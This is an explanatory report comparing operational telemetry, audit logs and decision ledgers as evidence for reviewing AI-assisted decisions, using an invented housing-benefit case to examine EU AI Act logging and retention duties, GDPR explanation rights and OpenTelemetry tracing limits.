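# Reconstructing AI-assisted decisions after the fact: telemetry, audit logs and decision ledgers compared

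## Three kinds of record and the questions a reviewer asks

An AI-assisted decision is a decision about a person or a case that draws on an AI system's output, whether or not a human makes the final choice. Examples include a bank refusing a loan based on a machine-computed credit score and a recruiter picking candidates using software-written interview summaries.

The definition is deliberately wide. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses a similar one, which covers both software that produces a decision directly and software that only produces information on which a person then decides. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, reserves its stricter rules for solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. That narrower class can leave out a case in which a clerk confirms a recommendation, because formally the clerk has decided. But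 the person at the end of the process may see only a summary, a score or a shortened list of options that the software prepared, as James Alan Miller points out in an article for TechTarget, a publisher on business software.

People often challenge AI-assisted decisions months later, when the software has changed and nobody remembers one file among thousands. The reviewer, who may be an appeals officer, an auditor or a judge, then depends on records, and three kinds can help. Operational telemetry consists of the measurements, traces and messages that a running system emits so that engineers can keep it working. A security audit log shows who or what accessed or changed a system, when, and whether the attempt succeeded. A decision ledger holds the evidence, AI output, rule, human action and reasons behind each decision, organised by case. It is append-only, so staff can add entries but not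 rewrite old ones.

### An invented case

In an invented example, a city office decides 40,000 housing-benefit claims a month with the help of an AI assistant. On 3 March 2026, the assistant reads a claimant's payslip as 2,600 euros, above the income ceiling of 2,200, and recommends refusal. A caseworker confirms the refusal after 48 seconds. On 12 October, 223 days later, the claimant complains that a corrected payslip for 1,900 euros had been in the system since 1 March, two days before the decision. By then, the office has decided about 290,000 other claims.

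Several explanations fit these facts. The upload may have failed, or it may have succeeded but gone into the wrong file. The assistant may have opened the older payslip, or opened the newer one and misread it. The caseworker may have had both documents on screen and missed the second. Or the claimant may have the date wrong. Who has to fix the problem depends on which explanation is correct, and a bare note that the office refused the claim on 3 March is consistent with all of them.

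### Seven questions

To choose between the stories, and to judge whether the office acted properly, the reviewer needs answers to these questions:

1. What did the office decide? Here, a refusal, with its date and the period that it covers.
2. On which evidence? The reviewer has to know which payslips were in the file on 3 March and which of them the assistant opened.
3. Which model produced the output, and in which configuration? The configuration includes the instructions given to the model, its settings and any software that turns a scanned page into text.
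4. Under which rule? It matters which edition of the rule set the ceiling at 2,200 euros and what counted as income under it.
5. What did the human see and do? The caseworker may have had the payslip on screen, or only the figure 2,600 and a button.
6. Who authorised the system for this use, and on what conditions?
7. Is the record intact, or could someone have changed it since?

Brandes (2026) argues for a different list of ten questions in *Record Sufficiency*, a preprint by an independent researcher. He tests each question by leaving it unanswered and asking whether a reader can still explain the decision, see the limits of what it settles, derive it again and challenge it. Both his list and the seven questions cover the evidence, the rule and the outcome. His also covers matters a claimant would care about, such as what the decision does not establish and where to send a challenge. It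 has no separate question for what the human saw or who approved the software.

It is easy to answer the question about the rule badly, by naming a rule without explaining why it applies. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that restrict a user's content to name the ground and explain why the content falls under it. Brandes sampled 25 published statements from 25 platforms. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule, and on a stricter reading the number rose to 24. The sample is small, a language model did the coding with Brandes checking it, and content moderation is very different from housing benefit. Still, most of the statements named a rule without giving the explanation that the law required.

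None of the seven questions is about whether the refusal was right. Brandes separates the truth of a record from the merits of the decision, which is useful because a true and detailed record of a wrong decision lets a reviewer find the mistake. He also points out that nobody can establish that an entry is true by examining the entry alone, since a false one can have the same form. The reviewer has to inspect the documents the entry cites or find a second record whose author the decision-maker does not control. This is a good reason to keep more than one kind of record, provided that different people control them.

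### What each record can settle

Engineers organise much of their telemetry into traces, each of which follows one request through a system as a series of timed steps called spans. A trace of the request on 3 March might show the assistant fetching a document, calling the model and writing a result, and how long each step took. The security audit log for the same morning might show that the caseworker's account opened the claim and saved a change. Neither record would normally contain the 2,200-euro ceiling or the caseworker's reason for agreeing.

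| | Operational telemetry | Security audit log | Decision ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep the system working | Detect and investigate improper access or changes | Account for each decision |
| Usual reader | Engineers | Security staff and auditors | Appeals officers, auditors, courts |
| Unit of record | One request, or one timed step within it | One access or change | One decision in one case |
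| Completeness | Often a sample | Every event of the types that the operator chose to log | Every decision, if staff cannot close a case without an entry |
| Typical retention period | Days or weeks | Months or years | As long as someone can challenge the decision |
| Questions a reviewer can settle | Which model and configuration ran; which document the system fetched, if engineers chose to capture it | Who opened, replaced or deleted a document; who changed the configuration | What the office decided, on which evidence, with which model, under which rule, and what the human saw and did |
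| Questions that stay open | The rule, the reasons, the human's part | What the human saw on screen and why they agreed | Whether the entry is true; who authorised the system, unless the entry cites the approval |

The retention periods in the table reflect common practice and vary considerably. The EU AI Act requires the automatic logs of high-risk AI systems to be kept for at least six months, once those duties apply (Solozobov, 2026, *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*). The complaint in the benefit case arrives after more than seven months.

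Two of the reviewer's questions do not clearly belong to any of the three records. The approval to use the assistant on benefit claims is probably recorded in meeting minutes or a procurement file, and an audit log shows only which account switched the software on. The reviewer can check whether a record is intact only if the office prepared for this in advance, for instance with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short fingerprint of the one before.

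Solozobov, also an independent researcher, surveyed more than 25 existing record formats and found none that covers a whole decision. Machine-learning tools log the model's run, rule engines log which rules fired, and monitoring tools log the health of the system. OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for telemetry, has no place for the rationale of a decision or the alternatives considered. The security controls in NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue, prescribe what an audit record should contain but don't supply a data format. In Solozobov's comparison, only his own format covers everything, but he set the criteria himself, so the ranking deserves little weight. His description of the gap is more persuasive, because the formats he reviews serve different purposes.

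*Brain API* (2026), which describes a control layer that checks software agents' requests against policy, makes a narrower comparison with a similar result. It tests how many of six auditor's questions can be answered from a single record. All six could be answered from the paper's own decision record, but only two from the log of an ordinary admission checker, which only accepts or rejects a request. The size of the difference largely reflects the choice of questions, which were the paper's own and included two about alternatives that an admission checker never receives. Still, a log of verdicts does not contain the options that were not chosen.

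The three records are much more useful when they share a correlation identifier, which lets a reviewer match entries across them to the same case or request. Without one, someone has to use timestamps to match the caseworker's 48 seconds to the right trace, in an office that handles well over a thousand claims a day.

Authors do not agree on what to call these records. In the TechTarget article, an "audit trail" is the plain log of who did what and when, and Miller contrasts it with a "decision trail" that also covers the evidence, the AI output and the human review. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, use "audit trail" for a tamper-evident ledger of changes and approvals across a model's whole life. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) reserves "audit" for structured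 evidence that can support a ruling, and treats logging as a separate, lesser function. In *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), "telemetry" includes why a system acted and whether it had permission. "Decision ledger" has no standard meaning, and "decision record" and "decision trail" often refer to much the same thing. Anyone comparing two products that both offer an audit trail therefore has to check which fields each one records.

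### Reconstruction, replay and explanation

Reconstruction means establishing from records how a past decision came about. People sometimes confuse it with replay or with explaining the model. Replay means rerunning the same system on the same inputs to see whether it gives the same output. Explaining the model means describing how it got from its input to its output.

Replay can be the most direct test for simple software, but a program's behaviour may depend on its surroundings, such as a database whose contents keep changing. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) consider capturing the entire environment so that an analyst can rerun the program, but call this unwieldy. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* recommends aiming for exact replay only in the part of a system that enforces policy, since full replay of a model's probabilistic reasoning may be impractical.

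Even a perfect replay shows only that the assistant's reading is repeatable. Suppose the office still has the file that the assistant opened on 3 March, runs the assistant again and gets the same 2,600 euros. That result doesn't show whether the assistant should have opened that file, or anything about the caseworker. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes the more general point that many logs hold enough to replay a decision but too little to judge whether the right data was available or the model was fit for the purpose.

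Explanations of the model have a similar limitation. An explanation might identify the line on the payslip from which the assistant took its figure, which would help if the assistant had misread a digit but not if the newer payslip had never reached it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that problems often begin outside the model, in an organisation's purpose for using it or in the assumptions of the people around it. A reconstruction can use both a replay and an explanation alongside other evidence.

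### Where the distinction comes from

Kroll and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and legal scholars, gave a clear early statement of the concern with individual decisions rather than systems in general. They observed that publishing a rule does not tell a person whether the authority applied it in their case. They proposed a baseline called procedural regularity. The authority must use the same policy for every decision, and must fix and record that policy before it knows whom the policy will affect. Anyone with the policy and the inputs must be able to reproduce each result, and no interested party may control any random choice. They acknowledged explicitly that a process can meet all of these conditions and still apply a bad policy.

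They also told programmers that meeting a specification is not enough, because legislators often leave laws vague, sometimes on purpose, and courts fill in the details when a dispute arises. Designers should therefore build systems that someone can review afterwards. The proposal suits fully automated processes best, since what the caseworker did in 48 seconds cannot be reproduced from any policy and inputs.

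In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) proposed using provenance methods to expose decision pipelines, which consist of the inputs to a decision, the decision itself and its later effects. Provenance is the chain of sources and processing steps that produced a piece of information, and researchers already recorded it so that others could repeat their experiments. Singh, Cobbe and Norval worried that people tend to lose sight of data when it passes from one component or organisation to another, so a faulty sensor in one system can cause harm in a second without anyone seeing the connection. A payslip that passes from an upload page through a document store to an AI assistant is open to the same problem, particularly if different companies run the parts.

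Cobbe and colleagues then considered the whole organisation. They drew on English administrative law, in which courts mostly review whether a public body followed a proper process, rather than the merits of its decision. Their framework covers commissioning a system, building the model, using it in decisions and investigating later, with records at every stage. They insist that records of the decision itself show what actually happened, because daily practice tends to depart from written procedure. For example, a rule that caseworkers must open every document does not prove that a particular caseworker did so.

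The same authors warn against recording everything. The records take up enormous storage and expose vulnerable people, and a reviewer may find too much material as hard to use as too little. The authors recommend that an organisation first work out who is likely to demand an account of each stage and what that person would need to see.

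## Finding out what must be provable, and for how long

Laws often specify who can demand an account of a decision and what they can ask for. An organisation can go through each law that covers its decisions and note which facts would answer each request and how late the request could arrive. This tells it what to record and how long to keep each record. The EU AI Act is a natural place to start because it has a logging duty specifically for AI systems, but that duty covers only part of what a reviewer of the benefit case would need.

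### What the AI Act's logs are for

The duty applies to high-risk AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's eligibility for essential public benefits. An assistant that recommends refusing housing benefit is very probably high-risk, though a tool used only for a narrow procedural task, such as sorting uploads by type, might not be. The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. In the benefit case, a software company would be the provider and the city office would be the deployer.

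Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The current text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, gives three purposes for these logs: to help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to help the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and to help the deployer monitor its operation. All three concern how the system behaves across many uses, and none mentions a person who contests one result.

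The general duty does not specify which data to record. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* explains that an organisation has to work that out from its risk assessment and the system's intended purpose. Two providers could therefore log different data and both argue that they had complied. A provider that treats an overlooked document as a risk will log which documents the assistant opened, while one concerned mainly with system failures might log crashes.

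CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), a draft European standard on logging, defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct, from the automatic logs, how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Logs that meet this definition could show that on 3 March the approved version of the assistant was running and the office was using it on benefit claims, as intended, even if they contained no trace of the claimant's payslip.

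Article 12(3) goes further for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Their logs must include at least when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. That comes close to a record of each case, since it connects an input to a result and to particular people, but it leaves out the rule, the reasons and whatever the authority did next. It also covers the input only where the search found a match, so a benefit log built the same way would include the documents the assistant found but not the one it missed.

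*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual approach to the general duty, logging inputs, outputs, versions and errors, is not enough to comply where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight rather than from a single bad output. This reading of the law is debatable, since Article 12 does not explicitly mention recording how a human used the output, except in the biometric case. The argument does fit the benefit case well, because the caseworker's 48 seconds matter as much as the assistant's figure, and a log of system events could easily omit them.

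### Six months, and from when

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs that they control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

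Six months is therefore a minimum, and an organisation still has to ask what period suits the system's purpose. An office that deletes its logs as soon as six months have passed would have to argue that this period is appropriate for a system whose results people can contest for much longer. The duty covers only the automatic logs, so it sets no retention period for the payslips, the edition of the rule or the caseworker's reasons.

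Article 18 requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after it goes on the market, so the documentation can outlast the logs. In 2029, a reviewer might be able to get a full description of every version of the assistant but no log showing which version ran on 3 March 2026.

None of these logging duties took effect on that date. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply to high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including benefit decisions, from 2 December 2027, and to AI systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The amending text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26. For AI in products, however, it allows the Commission to limit certain requirements, possibly including logging, where product law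 already gives equivalent protection.

Older systems may have even longer to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, notes that the Omnibus also clarifies a grace period in Article 111(2). Under that provision, the rules apply to a system already on the market when they start only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline either way, which the Act as adopted in 2024 set at 2 August 2030. The city office bought its assistant before March 2026, so it might run the system for years before the Act required it to keep logs.

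### The state of the logging standards

Standards fill in the technical detail that the Act leaves out. They matter commercially because a provider that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. Two standards on logging are in preparation. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), ISO/IEC 24970 provides the technical content at international level, and prEN 18229-1 places that content within the European legal framework.

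ISO/IEC 24970 covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for event logging, for use alongside a risk management system, according to the public abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), from a German engineering association, summarises an earlier draft clause by clause. In that draft, three situations trigger logging: routine operation, automated monitoring and intervention by a human overseer. Much of the content listed for log entries concerns errors, such as the error code, its severity, the failed operation and the recovery steps taken. Entries also carry timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. The draft sets no fixed format and reserves long-term storage for logs that the law requires.

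This emphasis on errors suits engineers better than appeals officers. If the assistant opened the older payslip and read it correctly, there was no technical error, and the log would contain a normal run ending in a plausible figure.

In some respects prEN 18229-1 is more promising. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not happen, so a log could record that a new payslip arrived and the assistant never opened it. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the draft also requires logs to be kept until someone can identify and attribute the harm. It counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, even when the person affected doesn't know about it. A provider that took seriously the possibility of a wrongly refused claimant losing their home would struggle to justify keeping logs for only six months.

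Neither text is a harmonised standard. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed both as under development in July. prEN 18229-1 went to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026. CEN plans to publish it on 30 May 2027, about six months before the logging duty starts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, refers to a 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 24970 but lists the German version as a project. The international text may therefore be finished or nearly finished, while its European adoption is still under way.

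Only one standard supporting the Act had been harmonised by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing. That standard, EN 18286 on quality management, became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). It gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 only, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes, so the presumption doesn't cover logging. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out a temporary procedure that may speed up the other standards. Under it, an AI standard can skip the final vote after a positive round of comments, and the committee deals with those comments in the next version. If the logging draft takes this route, its first edition could be published with known objections unresolved.

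### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act, which is separate from the logging duties, gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except for critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can restrict this right, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

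Human involvement does not defeat the claim, so the caseworker's confirmation would not matter. But to answer the claim, the office would need facts that Article 12 does not require, especially what the caseworker did with the recommendation. Article 86 sets no deadline for the request and no retention period for the facts, so a person could make a valid request in the seventh month, after the office had lawfully deleted the logs.

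The date Article 86 starts to apply is open to argument. On one reading, it has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, because it is outside the chapter that contains the logging duties. On another, it applies only from December 2027, when the rules on the high-risk systems it refers to take effect. Both dates are after the refusal of 3 March.

The GDPR already entitles people, under Article 15(1)(h), to meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. She had a good credit score, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer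 profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary on the case. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic or adequate reasons for being unable to do so. A second court, which had to enforce that finding, asked the Court of Justice what the company had to provide.

The CJEU's press summary *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that the person must be able to understand and challenge the decision. The organisation must therefore describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can see which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the organisation believes that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's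 protected data, it must give that material to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the interests. National law cannot impose a general rule excluding access to trade secrets.

Each part of this reasoning requires something from the records. To describe the procedure "actually applied", the office needs the version and settings in use on 3 March, since the assistant may work differently by October. To say which data it used, the office needs a note of which payslip the assistant opened and which figure it took from that payslip. To explain what would have changed the result, the office needs the 2,200-euro ceiling and the definition of income in force that day, so that it can tell the claimant that an income of 1,900 euros would have passed the income test. Finally, the office needs a contract that lets it obtain the supplier's confidential configuration for a court.

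This right may not cover the benefit case, because Article 22 concerns decisions based solely on automated processing and a caseworker confirmed this one. The Court read the article broadly in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) in December 2023, holding that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. That case involved a score passing from one company to another, so it doesn't settle whether Article 22 applies when an office's own software makes a recommendation to its own staff. A court would probably want to know how much the caseworker contributed. The 48 seconds and the share of recommendations that caseworkers overrule would both be relevant, but the office can show neither unless it records them. Even if the claimant loses this point, the ordinary right of access under Article 15 covers the personal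 data in her file.

The text of these rights could change. In autumn 2026, the Council of the EU agreed its position on proposals to simplify data-protection law, according to Arthur Cox. The proposals are not yet law, so the existing GDPR still applies.

### Laws that start from the individual decision

Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. For consumer credit, the lender must keep the application, the information it used, the notice and the statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant. If it learns of an official investigation or enforcement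 proceeding, it must keep them until the matter ends.

This rule has applied for decades, whatever technology the lender uses. A retention period that starts with the notice is much easier to relate to a dispute than one that starts with a log entry. But the 25-month retention period is now shorter than the time applicants have to sue. They once had two years, so the records outlasted the deadline by a month. In 2010 Congress extended the deadline to five years but did not change the retention period, so a lender that deletes a file on the first permitted day can be sued almost three years later.

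California's rules for employers match the retention period to the complaint deadline better. The state Civil Rights Council's regulations on automated-decision systems took effect on 1 October 2025. They cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or facilitates a human one, so they still apply when a manager confirms the system's decision. Employers must keep the system's input and output data, along with applications and selection criteria, for four years from the creation of the record or the personnel action, whichever is later. Workers generally have three years to file a discrimination complaint with the state, so the records should still exist when a complaint arrives.

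Canada's Guideline E-23, by contrast, focuses on models. From 1 May 2027, the federal regulator of banks and insurers will expect institutions to keep an inventory of their models, including AI models, and to document, validate and monitor each one in proportion to its risk. These documents would help a reviewer find out who approved a model and what its known weaknesses were, but not why a particular customer was turned down, because the guideline does not call for a record of each decision.

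### Working out the period for the benefit case

Suppose the AI Act's logging duty had applied on 3 March 2026 and the office had chosen to keep its logs for the minimum six months. It could have deleted them on 3 September, after 184 days. The complaint came 39 days later, on day 223, so the reviewer would not have had the logs.

A better method starts from the last day on which someone could open a challenge. National law sets these deadlines and they vary widely, so the figures here are invented, like the case itself. In this example, a claimant has one year to request a review. The office then has three months to reply, and the claimant has one more month to appeal to a court. Separately, the claimant has three years to sue for damages.

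The office needs to plan for the longest period for *opening* a challenge, not for all of these periods added together. An appeal can follow only if the claimant has requested a review, and the office then knows about the dispute and can suspend deletion for that file. The period for opening a challenge ends on 3 March 2027 for a review and on 3 March 2029 for damages. A court may take some time to notify the office of a claim filed on the last day, so a margin of three months is sensible, which gives 3 June 2029. The office deletes the record on that date unless a challenge has arrived, in which case it keeps the record until the last appeal is over.

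In some countries a deadline runs from the day the person discovered the mistake. The office cannot know that day, so it has to use whatever absolute limit the law sets, or choose a cut-off and be ready to defend it.

The result is a retention period of 39 months. The GDPR is a reason to shorten it, because organisations may keep data that identify people only as long as the purpose requires, and may not collect more than they need. The AI Act does not override this, since the Omnibus restates that the GDPR continues to apply. At 40,000 claims a month, the archive would hold about 240,000 decisions with a six-month period and about 1.56 million with 39 months. Nearly all of those decisions will never be challenged, and a breach would expose the incomes of a large part of the city's poorer residents.

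The GDPR recognises legal disputes as a reason to keep data. The right to erasure does not cover data needed for legal claims, and a person who needs their data for a claim can ask an organisation to keep the data after it no longer needs them. The Court of Justice has also objected to retention that is too short. In *Rijkeboer* (C-553/07), decided in 2009 under the GDPR's predecessor, Rotterdam kept basic data about its residents for a long time but kept the information on who had received those data for only one year. The Court held that this did not strike a fair balance unless the city could show that longer storage would be an excessive burden. An office could face a similar objection if it kept a refusal on file for years but deleted the evidence of how it reached that decision.

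The office can largely satisfy both sides by setting a retention period for each fact instead of one for the whole archive. The dates below follow from the invented deadlines.

| Fact to record | Who might ask for it | What the office keeps | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal, its date and its reasons | Claimant, court | Full entry | 3 June 2029 |
| The evidence used | Claimant, court, data-protection authority | The payslip that the assistant opened and the figure it read | 3 June 2029 |
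| Other evidence in the file on 3 March | Claimant, court | A list with upload times and a hash of each document | 3 June 2029 |
| The caseworker's part | Claimant, court | What was on screen, the action taken and the time spent | 3 June 2029 |
| Model, configuration and rule | Claimant, court, market regulator | Version numbers in the case entry; one shared copy of each version | Case entry: 3 June 2029. Shared copy: as long as any case refers to it |
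| Approval of the system | Court, auditor | One shared copy, with its conditions | As long as any case refers to it |
| Remaining automatic logs | Market regulator, provider, reviewer | Technical detail not copied into the case entry | 3 March 2027 |

The shared copies are easy to keep. A rule or a set of model instructions normally contains no personal data, so the GDPR's limit on storage time does not apply to it, and one copy serves all the claims decided under it. The office has to store that copy itself, because the model's supplier may keep its own records for a much shorter time.

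For documents that the assistant never opened, the office can store a hash instead of an extra copy. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. If the claimant produces the 1,900-euro payslip in October, the office can compute its hash and compare it with the list. A match shows that the same file was there on 1 March, provided nobody has altered the list. She must still have the identical file, though, because a new scan of the payslip would have a different hash. An office that considers this too much to expect of claimants should keep the documents themselves.

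The entry on the caseworker also needs care, because the 48 seconds are personal data about an employee. The office should decide in advance who may look at them and for what purpose, so that a record meant for appeals is not used to rank staff by speed.

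## Operational telemetry: what it captures and what it drops

Few organisations would keep operational telemetry for anywhere near 39 months, because engineers rarely need old data to fix a slow or broken system. But telemetry is the record the city office most likely already has, because large systems are hard to run without it. It would also have contained the most exact account of what the assistant did on 3 March.

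### Following the claim through the system

Telemetry takes three main forms: metrics, logs and traces. A metric is a number that summarises many requests, such as the average response time over a minute. A log is a series of timestamped messages that programmers told the software to write, for example "page 2 unreadable". A trace records the steps in handling a request, each as a span with a start time, a duration and named fields called attributes. Each span also includes the identifiers of its trace and of the span that started it, so a viewer can arrange the steps as a tree.

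Suppose the caseworker opens the claim at 09:14 and the assistant starts work. It searches the claimant's documents, a step known as retrieval. It then sends what it found to a language model, along with its instructions, and saves the model's response as a recommendation. An invented trace of these steps might look like this:

| Span | Starts at | Takes | Main attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent benefit-assistant` | 0.00 s | 4.20 s | Agent version: 3.2 |
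| `retrieval claim-documents` | 0.05 s | 0.21 s | Data source: claim-documents |
| `chat model-a` | 0.30 s | 3.70 s | Model requested: model-a. Model that responded: model-a-2026-01. Input: 2,950 tokens. Output: 140 tokens. Finish reason: stop |
| `execute_tool save_recommendation` | 4.02 s | 0.15 s | Tool name: save_recommendation |

The first span covers the whole request, and the other three are steps within it. Tokens are short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. "Stop" means the model finished its answer normally. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows a real tree of the same shape, with model calls and tool calls beneath one agent span.

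The same request also adds to the metrics. The walkthrough covers two, which record how long model calls take and how many tokens they use. They would help the office notice if the assistant became slower or more expensive. But once the claim's 3.70 seconds are added to the totals, nobody can recover that figure from them.

A reviewer can tell from the trace that the assistant searched the documents before it called the model, and that no step failed. The reviewer can't tell whether the assistant opened the older payslip, or opened the newer one and misread it. The trace also doesn't record what the caseworker did in the 48 seconds before confirming. The confirmation is a new request with its own trace, so that time appears only as a gap between the two.

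### Required fields and optional ones

The field names in the example come from OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, a shared vocabulary that lets tools from different companies read the same data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only the type of operation and the provider for every model call. It also requires the name of the requested model if that name is available. It recommends but does not require the name of the model that responded and settings such as temperature, which affects how much the output varies.

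The provider field can be wrong. Many companies offer their models through an interface compatible with OpenAI's, so software may record "openai" for a model that another company supplied. A reviewer who wants to know which model ran should also check the recorded name of the responding model and the server address.

The assistant's own version is a separate field, which OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* calls for only when the application makes it available. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists a field for the name of the prompt (the text given to the model), but none for its version number. If the supplier had reworded the assistant's instructions in February and kept the old name, these fields would be the same before and after the change.

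### Why prompts and outputs are usually missing

By default, software that follows the conventions does not record the instructions and documents sent to the model or the model's answer. According to OpenTelemetry, this content is often sensitive and large, so storing it can be expensive or conflict with regulation, and an organisation may want different people to have access to operational data and to users' data. In the benefit office, for example, an engineer investigating a slow server does not need to read claimants' payslips.

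An organisation that wants the content can attach it to the spans, which suits test systems best. For live systems with sensitive data, the project recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting a reference to it on the span.

Software that supports this second method should pass the content to the external store even when it discards the trace, which could preserve the evidence for every decision. But if the only reference to the stored content is on a discarded span, the office has the payslip text but no easy way to find it. OpenTelemetry's documentation still lists a standard way to record these references as future work. The office would do better to put the reference in the case record too.

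The list of retrieved documents is another optional field, and in the benefit case it would matter most. If the list contained only the older payslip, the search had missed the newer one. If it contained both, the fault probably lay with the model or the software that prepared its input. The conventions specify an identifier and a relevance score for each document but no version. A document store that keeps the same identifier when a claimant replaces a file would therefore produce the same entry for either payslip.

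### Sampling

Many organisations keep only some of their traces, a practice known as sampling. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* explains that most requests in a busy system look alike, so a sample of 1 percent or less can represent the rest very accurately. Such a sample is enough for an engineer checking how the system is performing, but not for a claimant asking about one particular request, whose trace may have been discarded and can't be replaced by another.

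With head sampling, the software determines at the start of a request whether to keep its trace, usually by a calculation on the trace's identifier that selects a fixed share. At 10 percent, the office keeps traces for 4,000 of its 40,000 monthly decisions and has none for the other 36,000. The selection does not depend on the outcome, so the refusal of 3 March had a one-in-ten chance of leaving a trace.

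The retention limit then removes the remaining traces. If the office deletes traces after 30 days, the trace of 3 March is gone by 2 April. The complaint arrives 193 days later, on 12 October, so recording every trace would not have helped.

The office has little reason to sample its traces. OpenTelemetry suggests considering sampling at 1,000 traces a second or more, and advises against it at tens of small traces a second or fewer, or where regulation forbids dropping data. Forty thousand claims a month is about one a minute, averaged around the clock. But the office may be sampling without having decided to. *OpenTelemetry Sampling*, a guide by the vendor Uptrace, says that OpenTelemetry's software keeps every trace by default, but recommends that most applications start by sampling a fixed percentage, with 10 percent as its example. In that setup, the first component to handle a request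 determines whether the trace is kept, and later components follow. If the first component is the city's busy web portal, a sampling rate chosen for page views would also determine which benefit decisions are traced.

Tail sampling decides whether to keep a trace after all or most of the request's spans are available, so engineers can keep every trace that contains an error and every unusually slow one. This is much better for finding faults, but it would miss the wrong refusal. The search returned a document, the model read a number from it, and the assistant saved a recommendation, all in 4.2 seconds and without an error. The software could not detect that a better payslip existed.

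Engineers can also write a rule that keeps traces with a particular attribute. The office could add its own attribute for the recommendation and keep every trace marked "refuse". That rule would have kept the trace for this claim, but it would miss cases where the assistant wrongly recommended paying a claimant less than she was owed. Tail sampling is harder to run because the system must hold a lot of data before it decides which traces to keep. A sampler that falls behind may switch to a simpler method, so the record can become less selective when the system is busiest.

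### What a surviving trace can lack

Even when the office has turned on content capture and kept the trace, the content may be incomplete. The conventions let software truncate long messages, and the systems that store telemetry often limit field size. If the assistant sent the model five documents and the software cut the text after the second, a reviewer can't tell whether the corrected payslip was among the other three.

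Redaction deliberately removes material. Software might replace names and amounts with asterisks before the data leave the office, which protects claimants but may also remove the figure of 2,600 euros. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, Wang (2026) describes an export option in his own company's product that strips out inputs and outputs but keeps token counts, timings and model names, so it doesn't hinder an investigation of slow responses.

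Some steps never appear because nobody added code to record them. Wang gives the example of a gateway, a component through which an organisation routes its calls to models. The gateway can record those calls, but not a search that the application ran on its own.

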